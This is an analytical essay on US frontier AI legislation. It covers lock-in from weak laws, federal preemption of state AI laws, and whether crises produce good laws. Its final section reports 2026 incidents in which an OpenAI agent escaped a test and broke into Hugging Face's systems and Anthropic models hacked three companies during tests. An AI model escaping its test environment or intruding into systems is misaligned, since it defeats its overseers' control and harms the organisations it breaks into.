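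This history shows the risks of poor drafting more than the risks of narrow laws. The 1976 act covered tens of thousands of substances and included a power to ban them, so its scope resembled that of a comprehensive frontier AI bill. It failed because of what the government had to prove. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power raises the same issue, since the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The history also shows the value of leaving states free to act. The industry accepted reform partly because of state laws, and a federal ban on stricter state AI laws would remove that pressure.

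### Lock-in or lack of support?

The forty years between the two chemicals laws do not prove lock-in, because Congress might have passed nothing stronger even without the first law. Proving lock-in would require evidence that a stronger law had enough support to pass, or nearly enough, and that the weaker law reduced that support.

The Clean Air Act's 1970 provisions on toxic air pollutants also made the EPA proceed one substance at a time, and in twenty years it set standards for only seven. In 1990 Congress replaced that system with a list of 189 pollutants and standards based on what the cleanest plants achieved, which shows there was support for stricter regulation of toxic substances. Congress was already revising the act, in part because many cities had missed its 1987 smog deadline. Nothing similar forced Congress to revisit the chemicals law. That looks like lock-in, though the asbestos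 ruling that exposed the law's weakness didn't come until 1991.

Europe's experience suggests that lock-in only partly explains why weak chemical rules lasted much longer in the United States. The European rules also exempted about 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981, and regulators learned little about most of them, but the European Union replaced that system after 25 years. American politics probably explains some of the difference.

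Suppose Congress passes an incident-reporting law for AI in 2027 and still has no comprehensive law in 2030. That would be weak evidence that the reporting law blocked a stronger one, because Congress had not passed a comprehensive law before 2027 either. Better evidence would be a senator abandoning a stronger bill and giving the reporting law as the reason, or a court striking down a state's audit requirement because of the federal law. An advocate can foresee the court decision by reading the reporting bill, but can only guess whether its passage would lead a senator to abandon a stronger one.

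### Does a mild measure reduce support for a strong one?

*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) tested whether a mild measure weakens support for a strong one. The mild measure was a nudge that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan by default and let them opt out. The strong measure was a carbon tax. The researchers asked some participants about the tax alone and others about both measures. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was also on offer, even though participants could support both. The effect appeared across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking.

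The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much for it. In line with this, the effect went away when the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and support for the nudge did not fall.

Related experiments have given mixed results. Seth Werfel (2017) found that Japanese respondents who first filled in a checklist of their own energy-saving habits were less willing to support a carbon tax. But Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that drawing attention to personal behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Both studies concern what people do at home, so neither directly replicates an experiment about two government policies.

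The carbon experiments probably overstate the risk that a weak AI law would block a stronger one. Participants considered both policies in one sitting, whereas a reporting law and a comprehensive frontier bill might come before Congress years apart. A carbon tax raises people's bills, so they have a reason to hope a cheaper policy will be enough. A large company would pay for an AI audit, and most voters would not notice the cost. Members of Congress also respond to party leaders, donors and committee chairs as well as to voters. The result from people involved in policymaking is therefore the most relevant to AI, but it reflects individual opinions, not votes on a bill.

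Public opinion has shown little sign of the effect so far. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey from earlier that year in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. California and New York had already passed their frontier laws by then. But few respondents had likely heard of them, and a federal law would get far more attention.

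The finding about disclosure suggests that advocates who support a narrow measure can take a fairly easy precaution by saying plainly how little it does. Sponsors have an incentive to make it sound strong. Rep. Jay Obernolte, for example, said in a statement from his office that the FRONTIER Act "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk", and voters who believe that have less reason to ask for anything more.

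### Preemption in the June 2026 draft

Section 121, the preemption clause of the Great American AI Act, would forbid any state to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The phrase "continue in effect" means the clause would suspend existing laws as well as block new ones, although news reports described it as a freeze on state laws.

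The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it. That includes choosing training goals, training the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release. The safety plans that California and New York require, and the audits in Illinois, mainly cover these activities, so those parts of the three state laws would probably lapse.

The clause is also broader than the federal duties that would replace state law. It covers any AI model, while the federal duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. The draft sets that threshold at $50 million a year, and the duties to publish a safety plan and hire auditors start at $500 million. A state could not regulate how a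 smaller company trains its models, even though no equivalent federal rule would apply.

Section 121 leaves several kinds of state law in place. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, and their courts could still hear common-law claims. States could also regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, including how it offers the model to the public. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident and audit reports and sue under the federal act.

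Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. In most of the title on frontier models, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but Section 121's own definition requires only that a developer make it "available for use". A state could argue that a company deploys a model when it gives its own engineers access, so state rules on internal use survive. The company would argue that the model is still in development. A court would have to settle the dispute, possibly after much of the three years had passed.

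Most of the federal duties would expire with the preemption, and several would start well after it.

| Part of the June draft | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on state rules for model development (section 121) | On enactment | After 3 years |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, established by law (section 102) | Within 60 days | After 3 years |
| System for reporting serious incidents (section 111) | Within 180 days | After 3 years |
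| Published safety plans (section 111) | Within 1 year | After 3 years |
| Outside audits (section 112) | Within 1 year | After 3 years |
| Whistleblower protection (section 113) | On enactment | No end date |

States would lose their powers immediately, while developers could take up to a year to publish a federal safety plan and hire an auditor, so the audit system might operate for only about two of the three years. If Congress did not act before the three years ended, the audits and incident reports would stop, and the federal testing center would lose its legal basis. The suspended state laws would probably become enforceable again, because preemption normally overrides a state law without repealing it.

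The bargain still offered advocates of safety regulation audits every six months, which would go beyond anything California or New York requires, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the three-year limit and the new duties as an effort to make preemption politically workable after the ten-year moratorium failed in 2025. Many Democrats were not persuaded. Hendrix reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

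### The FRONTIER Act and Trahan's revision

The FRONTIER Act's ceiling, section 9, covers only new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. States could therefore regulate other aspects of how companies develop models, which gives them more room than the June draft did. But they would have less room on incident reporting, because the June draft preserved state rules on activities after deployment, while section 9 would displace state incident reporting at any stage.

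The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" could be read as exempting laws already in force. A Utah legislator criticized the bill's preemption as lasting three years, but the summary mentions no sunset clause. A permanent ceiling would be much worse for the states than a temporary one, so an advocate should settle both points before endorsing the bill.

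The FRONTIER Act could also reduce some developers' obligations. California's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal duty to publish a safety plan would apply only to those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would have to publish a plan under California law but not under the federal act. If section 9 displaced the California duty, the company would have to produce only the lighter reports required of every frontier developer.

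Trahan was preparing a different version in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal act, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

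This floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if the federal deadline were 15 days, as in the June draft. It would need a method for comparing state and federal laws when each is stricter in some respects, since a state might require faster reports but impose smaller fines. Federal medical privacy rules, which also preserve "more stringent" state laws, define that phrase and apply it to individual provisions.

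The revision would remove most of the legal lock-in, but also most of what developers and Republicans wanted from the bargain, because a company could still face different rules in each state that chose to go further. A floor would probably make it easier for Trahan to win over Democrats who rejected the June draft, but harder to get the Republican votes she would need in the Senate.

### One national standard, and AI Now's objection

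Supporters of a ceiling argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should answer to one set of rules. Section 121 opens with a similar finding that AI development is a matter of national economic significance and needs uniform oversight. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, called for a single framework that would give companies certainty, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the country behind China, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported.

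Safety is also an argument for uniform rules. Few people can competently audit a frontier model, and checking the same model against several slightly different state standards would waste their time. The federal government also has classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons that no state agency can match. These are good reasons for a federal law, but a floor would secure some of the same benefits. They justify a ceiling only if the burden of differing state laws outweighs what the stricter ones add. Three states have frontier laws so far, and they have borrowed heavily from one another.

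A ceiling also relies on Congress to keep its law up to date. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that federal action "just takes too long". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, liked the idea of a strong federal law but wanted states to keep their powers until one existed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a backstop while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake".

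Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, go further. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, they argue that weak regulation can do as much harm as none, because it legitimizes what companies already do. Their main example is facial recognition. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use, several technology companies began saying they supported regulation. Washington State then passed a law backed by Microsoft that, according to the paper, relied on optional audits and consultation. The paper also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047.

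In Washington, companies used a mild law to head off a statewide ban, but the case doesn't show that the law made a ban impossible. King County, which includes Seattle, was still free to go further, and in June 2021, a year after the state law passed, it barred its own agencies from using facial recognition.

Brennan and colleagues' argument is narrower than their headline. They call disclosure requirements necessary and urgent, but they most fear a federal law that requires basic disclosure and prevents states from requiring more. Their argument against such a law is persuasive, because the public would get little new protection and states could not add to it. The argument applies less well to the June draft, which included compulsory audits and an end date, and hardly at all to a reporting law that leaves states free to require more.

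### Terms that raise or lower lock-in

The most important factor is whether a federal bill sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws. A weak floor may still make Congress complacent, but California can pass a stronger law. If the bill sets a ceiling, California has to wait for Congress to act.

A sunset clause can make a ceiling less dangerous, though the record is mixed. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The outcome was different for cigarettes. A 1965 law required a mild warning on packs and stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. As that date approached, the commission prepared to act and the broadcasting regulator proposed to ban cigarette commercials. Congress then passed a stronger warning and a ban on radio and television advertising,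 but it also barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, with no end date.

The expiry date helped in the cigarette case because regulators were ready to impose stricter rules once it passed. The state AI laws suspended by the June draft could put similar pressure on developers, who would face those laws again if Congress let the preemption expire. That pressure would weaken if the states repealed their laws or disbanded the offices that enforce them. The draft also weakens it by ending the federal audits on the same day as the preemption, because advocates might agree to extend the preemption just to save the audits. A bill that ended the preemption after three years but kept the audits would put advocates in a better position.

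A review date is milder than a sunset clause. The June draft would require the director of the federal testing center to report to Congress by January 2028, and every year after, on incidents, outdated definitions and gaps in the center's legal powers. The reports would help anyone drafting a stronger bill, but Congress could ignore them, as it ignored the 1994 recommendations on toxic chemicals. A review has more effect if something will expire unless Congress acts.

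Rulemaking power lets an agency tighten requirements without a new law. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could issue rules on how developers assess and manage catastrophic risk, but only for three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for safety plans within 180 days and review them at least once a year. An administration that dislikes regulation could use this power to keep requirements weak, so a strong minimum in the statute is safer.

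The same bill also creates a less obvious form of lock-in by letting the under secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which models and companies it covers. Developers may well learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, and only Congress could then bring those models under the act.

Savings clauses, which list the state laws that a federal law leaves in place, need equal care. Without one, a court may find that Congress displaced state law by implication. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favors preemption, argued that another AI bill could have this effect merely by having federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Even a narrow reporting bill should therefore state that it does not displace stricter state laws. If Congress insists on barring states from going further, it could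 compromise by following the 2016 chemicals law, which preserved restrictions that states had imposed before April 22 of that year. Such a cutoff date in an AI bill would keep the California, New York and Illinois laws in force, but no other state could pass similar ones.

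## Do crises produce laws, and are they good ones?

Advocates who would hold a comprehensive frontier AI bill until a disaster expect the disaster to weaken opponents of regulation and produce the votes that bargaining cannot. They expect Congress to have only weeks to act, so members will take up whatever text is ready, and a group that starts drafting after the disaster will be too late.

gabsherm gives three American examples. The bank rescue of 2008 passed within days and followed a proposal that Treasury officials had prepared months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack, a Russian intrusion into government networks, became public. And surveillance proposals that had been waiting for support became the core of the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of September 11, 2001.

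The examples don't fully fit that account. Treasury staff had a ten-page memo of options ready in April 2008, but they didn't write the three-page bill until September. The House voted down the first full version, and Congress passed a far longer one four days later. Congress passed the cyberattack law fifteen months after the discovery of the hack, so it wasn't rushed. gabsherm also concedes that all three laws came out of relationships inside government. An outside group with a finished AI bill would still need a committee chair or a cabinet department to adopt it, and the department might have its own draft.

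### Chatham House's case for preparing

The fullest argument for preparing for a crisis concerns treaties rather than acts of Congress. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, four Chatham House researchers argue that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and smaller powers want access to the technology more than limits on it. International bodies have little power to enforce rules, companies have far more money and expertise than the agencies that might regulate them, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. A crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

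The researchers compare three past crises. In 2007 and 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and officials understood fairly well how the panic was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, though poorer countries had little say in either.

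WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked files at about a third of the hospital trusts in Britain's health service. Private firms and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response informally, and the country later centralized how it handles such attacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify what states should not target, but it led to little else because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

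The researchers cite COVID-19 as an example of failure. Governments argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone, and the World Health Organization had no power to stop them. In the pandemic agreement that its member states later adopted, important commitments on vaccines and funding are nonbinding or missing.

From these cases the researchers conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts the major powers about equally, and trusted experts and working institutions are already in place. Most of their recommendations follow from that:

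- Governments should draft treaties in separable parts, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and open back-channels between diplomats and between technical experts.
- They should fund AI safety institutes, give them a formal role in emergencies, and define in advance the conditions that would activate emergency powers, subject to judicial limits.
- Developers should build shutdown mechanisms into their systems and share more information with governments.
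- Allies should form rapid-response teams, rehearse crises together, plan how to establish and announce the cause of an incident, and help poorer countries prepare.

The researchers do not want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreement before one. Their argument supports having a text ready but gives little reason to postpone other laws. The financial response worked largely because the institutions already existed, and the emergency powers the researchers want would also have to be in place before a crisis. Even their main example of a draft that proved useful did not depend on a disaster. American officials had text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigeration and warm the climate, years before enough countries agreed to it in 2016.

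Exercises with European officials also suggest that some of the work has to be done before a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The simulated crisis did create political will, but international negotiations were too slow to help while it lasted. Without an agreed threshold for a crisis, the players also spent time debating whether they were in one.

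### Disasters that change little

Lists of laws passed after crises are misleading evidence of how often crises produce laws, because they leave out the crises that produced none. People who cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the Enron scandal, or the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 crash, have picked those cases because a law resulted. To learn how often disasters change policy, a researcher has to start with a list of disasters and check what Congress did after each one.

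In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such an event a *potential* focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. To qualify, an event must be sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come. It must also affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at about the same time. An AI incident can easily fail to meet the last condition, because the developer may discover it first and disclose it weeks later.

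Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of the events changed what Congress discussed. What happened next depended a good deal on who was already organized. An organized community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for safer building and more research. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief. Interest groups worked to contain issues as well as to expand them. After an AI disaster, developers would probably describe the cause as a fault they had already fixed.

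In *During Disaster* (2021), DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues add that many disasters never set off the mobilization that changes policy. They cite research finding that one-off events seldom open a policy window, and that windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem. They also warn against counting every law passed after a disaster as a policy change, because many only send more money to existing programs.

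The best example for advocates of holding a comprehensive AI bill for a crisis is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s, and one of the main obstacles was whether federal law should displace stricter state laws. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the states' powers in place. Advocates hope an AI disaster would get a stalled, broad bill passed in much the same way, with the preemption dispute settled in the states' favor. Congress took seventeen months to pass the oil spill law, so the opportunity to legislate after a crisis can last longer than a few weeks.

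### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Gun laws allow a more systematic test because mass shootings are common enough to count and occur more or less at random. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014 for *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019; later version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2020). They counted 169 mass shootings, which they defined as incidents unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime in which someone killed at least four people, including at least three who were neither relatives nor partners of the killer. They then compared how legislation changed in a state after a shooting with how it changed elsewhere.

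A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced over the following year in the state where it happened by about 15 percent, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Shootings with more deaths led to more bills. Mass shootings accounted for 0.13 percent of gun deaths, yet by the researchers' rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting had as much effect on new bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

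In states with Republican legislatures, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The researchers found no significant effect on laws enacted by Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall increase in laws tightening restrictions. However, legislatures of both parties did tighten the law after shootings with ten or more deaths, though that finding rests on only 11 observations.

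Florida tightened some gun laws after a mass shooting and loosened others. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, and within weeks the Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it passed a bill to let classroom teachers carry guns.

Two people classified each law in the study from a summary, and they agreed only about half the time, so the results on loosening and tightening use 37 percent of the laws. The method also can't detect a national reaction, because if a shooting led every state to pass the same law, there would be no difference between states to measure.

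The researchers suggest that the laws loosened because gun-rights supporters were better organized and because parties prefer to legislate on subjects where their voters trust them. Local demand seems a less likely explanation, because *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control advocates, by then much better organized, to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made news.

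That is an argument for preparing, but the results also suggest that a shock gives the party in power a chance to do what it already wanted. After a cyberattack by AI agents, a Congress worried mainly about China might fund faster military use of AI, even if a comprehensive frontier bill were already drafted.

### Sandy Hook, Uvalde and COVID-19

A crisis can fail to produce a law even when a proposal is ready and popular. In 1999, after the shooting at Columbine High School, the Senate voted to require background checks on buyers at gun shows, but the measure never became law. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, then wrote a compromise amendment extending checks to gun shows and online sales. In polls, about nine in ten Americans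 favored checks on all gun buyers. The amendment got 54 votes in the Senate on April 17, 2013, six fewer than it needed.

In 2019 and 2021, the House passed bills for nearly universal background checks. Then, in May 2022, gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. This time Congress passed a law within about a month. A few senators, including Chris Murphy and the Texas Republican John Cornyn, negotiated a narrower bill that could get 60 votes, and Congress used that instead of the bill it had ready.

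The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act allowed more time for background checks on gun buyers under 21, created specific federal crimes for gun trafficking, and paid for mental health care, school safety and state programs that let courts remove guns from dangerous people. It did not extend checks to all private sales, and it left out a higher minimum age for buying semiautomatic rifles, which the House had approved that same month. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it.

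Congress passed nothing after one massacre and a limited law after a second, though the issue was the same and much the same text was available both times. The stronger bill failed in both cases because too few Republican senators supported it, even after the crisis, and not because it wasn't ready. An AI bill might do better, because the parties are much less firmly divided over AI than over guns, and no group of voters defends frontier developers the way gun owners defend their rights. An advocate who waits for a crisis risks losing these advantages before it comes.

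Congress responded quickly to COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws enacted between March and August 2020. The first, which provided $8.3 billion for the emergency response, became law two days after its introduction. The largest authorized about $2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals. All eleven dealt with the current pandemic, mainly by providing money or loosening rules for existing programs, and none was meant to prevent the next one.

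Congress passed a law on preparedness in December 2022, when it attached the PREVENT Pandemics Act to an annual spending bill. The act created a White House office for pandemic policy and required Senate confirmation for the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An earlier version would also have set up an independent inquiry into the pandemic, modeled on the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, but Congress dropped it. Congress also did not provide the roughly $88 billion over five years that President Biden had requested to prepare for future pandemics. In September 2023, it let parts of its main law on health emergencies expire.

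Relief is easier to pass than prevention because it gives money to people who are suffering now, whereas prevention costs money or restricts somebody to prevent a disaster that may not happen. If an AI system knocked out a power grid, Congress could pay for repairs, compensate businesses and harden the grid against attack without imposing any duty on frontier developers. Each of these measures might be sensible, and members could truthfully say that they had acted.

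### Are laws made in panic worse?

Some supporters of regulation fear that a crisis will produce a bad law. Anthropic warned in an October 2024 essay that delay could lead to clumsy rules that hold back useful AI and still fail to prevent disasters. To avoid this, it proposed that developers publish safety policies and that governments encourage good ones while keeping the rules simple. As a frontier developer, Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer light rules, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for stronger ones. The essay urged governments to act within eighteen months, but that period ended in April 2026 without a federal law.

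Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument in June 2024 for passing moderate rules before a crisis. That September, she told a Senate subcommittee that lawmakers could act without settling how fast AI would advance. Her suggestions included transparency requirements, outside audits and whistleblower protections, which would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly.

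A crisis can spoil a law by focusing lawmakers on the last disaster. After September 11, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a new Department of Homeland Security whose main concern was terrorism. According to a summary of his work in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, Birkland found that this shift away from natural hazards weakened the capacity to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. An AI law written after a cyberattack could similarly neglect biological weapons.

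Haste can also let extreme provisions through, though it doesn't always. The three-page bank rescue bill of 2008 would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, but Congress removed that clause despite the panic. Slow drafting doesn't guarantee quality either, as the Toxic Substances Control Act showed. The case against crisis laws therefore relies on a plausible mechanism and some bad examples, but there are good and bad examples of both crisis laws and slowly drafted ones.

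Advocates of a pre-drafted bill accept that haste is dangerous, but argue that Congress can act fast without improvising if experts have already worked out the definitions, deadlines and appeals. The PATRIOT Act is a useful test of this claim because much of it existed before the September 11 attacks.

### How Congress assembled the PATRIOT Act

The Justice Department sent Congress a draft of what became the Patriot Act eight days after the September 11 attacks. It could move quickly because law enforcement officials had wanted many of the powers in it for years. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for easier use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, but Congress left them out of its 1996 terrorism law. Congress also dropped a provision in a 1999 methamphetamine bill that would have allowed officers to search a home and tell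 the owner later. Much of the act's title on money laundering came from bills that members of Congress had already introduced.

Some members tried to slow the bill down. The House Judiciary Committee rewrote the administration's proposal to add limits and approved its version by 36 votes to 0. House leaders then replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's and held a vote on it on October 12, before most members could have read it. The final bill passed the House by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. President Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks.

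Advance drafting made it easier to rush the bill here, because the administration could present a long, technical text almost at once, while its critics had no comparable text and very little time. Congress had rejected some of these ideas in calmer years, partly over concerns about civil liberties. After the attacks, supporters had enough votes to pass them largely without answering those concerns.

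Some of the old proposals also had little to do with terrorism. The power to delay notice of a search applied to any federal crime. In fiscal 2013, investigators made 11,129 requests to delay notice or extend a delay, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Most were for drug cases, which the 1999 proposal was meant to address. This fits Kingdon's observation that advocates attach solutions they already have to new problems.

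Another section, on business records, was written so loosely that it was used in ways its supporters had not expected. From 2006 the National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who had introduced the act in the House, said he had never intended this, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not allow it. Members who thought Congress was moving too fast had at least persuaded it to set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but when Congress reviewed them, it made 14 permanent.

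A pre-drafted AI bill need not turn out the same way. The Justice Department's proposals had been through some debate, but Congress had not examined them together as one bill before the crisis. Advocates can publish a complete text, as the Center for AI Policy did, and then look for a sponsor and a hearing at which developers and civil liberties groups attack it. A power to stop a company from developing a model on the grounds of "imminent catastrophic risk" particularly needs that scrutiny. Its drafters should know how a court would interpret the phrase, and how a hostile administration might use the power, before they ask a frightened Congress to vote for it.

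## What did Congress do after the AI incidents of summer 2026?

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December 1, 2026, despite several incidents that summer of the kind that people who favor waiting for a crisis expect to change minds. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was one of its own agents, which had escaped from a test, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, also during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further disclosures that month, some of them about OpenAI agents and government websites in the United States and Australia.

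After the incidents, Congress did not take up a bill that was already written, as advocates of waiting would have expected. Nor did it pass even a modest measure, which advocates of acting now would have expected because they see such measures as the ones that can pass. What happened in 2026 therefore doesn't fit either position well.

### Bills before and after the first disclosure

Two frontier AI bills were already public when the news broke. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of human control, and would require developers to take part. The other was the Great American AI Act, a long draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on June 4. Most of the other frontier AI bills followed within eight weeks of the news.

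| Bill and sponsors | Made public | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Energy Department program to test advanced models |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | June 4, 2026, as a draft | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| *Hugging Face discloses the break-in* | *July 16* | |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | July 21 | Testing framework for models before deployment; voluntary incident reports |
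| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | July 23 | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, in a stand-alone bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | July 23 | Duty to keep the ability to shut a model down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | September 3 | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | September 9 | Federal guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents |

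Sources disagree on some of these dates. Crowell & Moring date the FRONTIER Act to June, perhaps confusing it with the draft it came from, but U.S. House of Representatives records show that its sponsors introduced it on July 23. Dates can also differ because members announce bills before they introduce them. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed the last two bills in the table as announced but not introduced, but Crowell & Moring report that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar introduced theirs that month.

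The three July bills were less of a response to the break-in than their dates suggest. The FRONTIER Act developed from the June draft. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced his bill the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so his staff had probably written most of it before then.

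The sponsors then used the news to promote proposals they already had, much as Kingdon would have predicted. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, went further and said the kill switch bill addressed the problems the Hugging Face incident had caused.

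That claim is open to doubt, because the bill's reporting duty and emergency power depend on a "covered incident", and the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agent broke out during a test. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the agent is inside another company's systems. But the drafters did not have such a case in mind, which shows why a bill written in advance needs to be checked against the event that makes it popular.

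### The Senate talks and two attempts at a shortcut

The most promising bill, a revision of a 2023 AI accountability bill, never became public. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the original, which a committee approved in the previous Congress. They were revising it with Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Thune was especially well placed to advance it, because the majority leader decides what the Senate votes on. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the revised bill as early as the following week.

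Two days later Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed it. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives. These warnings may have influenced members of Congress at least as much as the July break-in. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists no new cosponsors for the AI Kill Switch Act between its introduction and September 15. Ten joined in the next three weeks, only one of them a Republican. The House was in recess for most of the earlier period, which accounts for some of the delay.

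The senators writing the bill were still debating what it should require. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described one idea as a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would have been a much heavier obligation than a reporting rule. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch bill and overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

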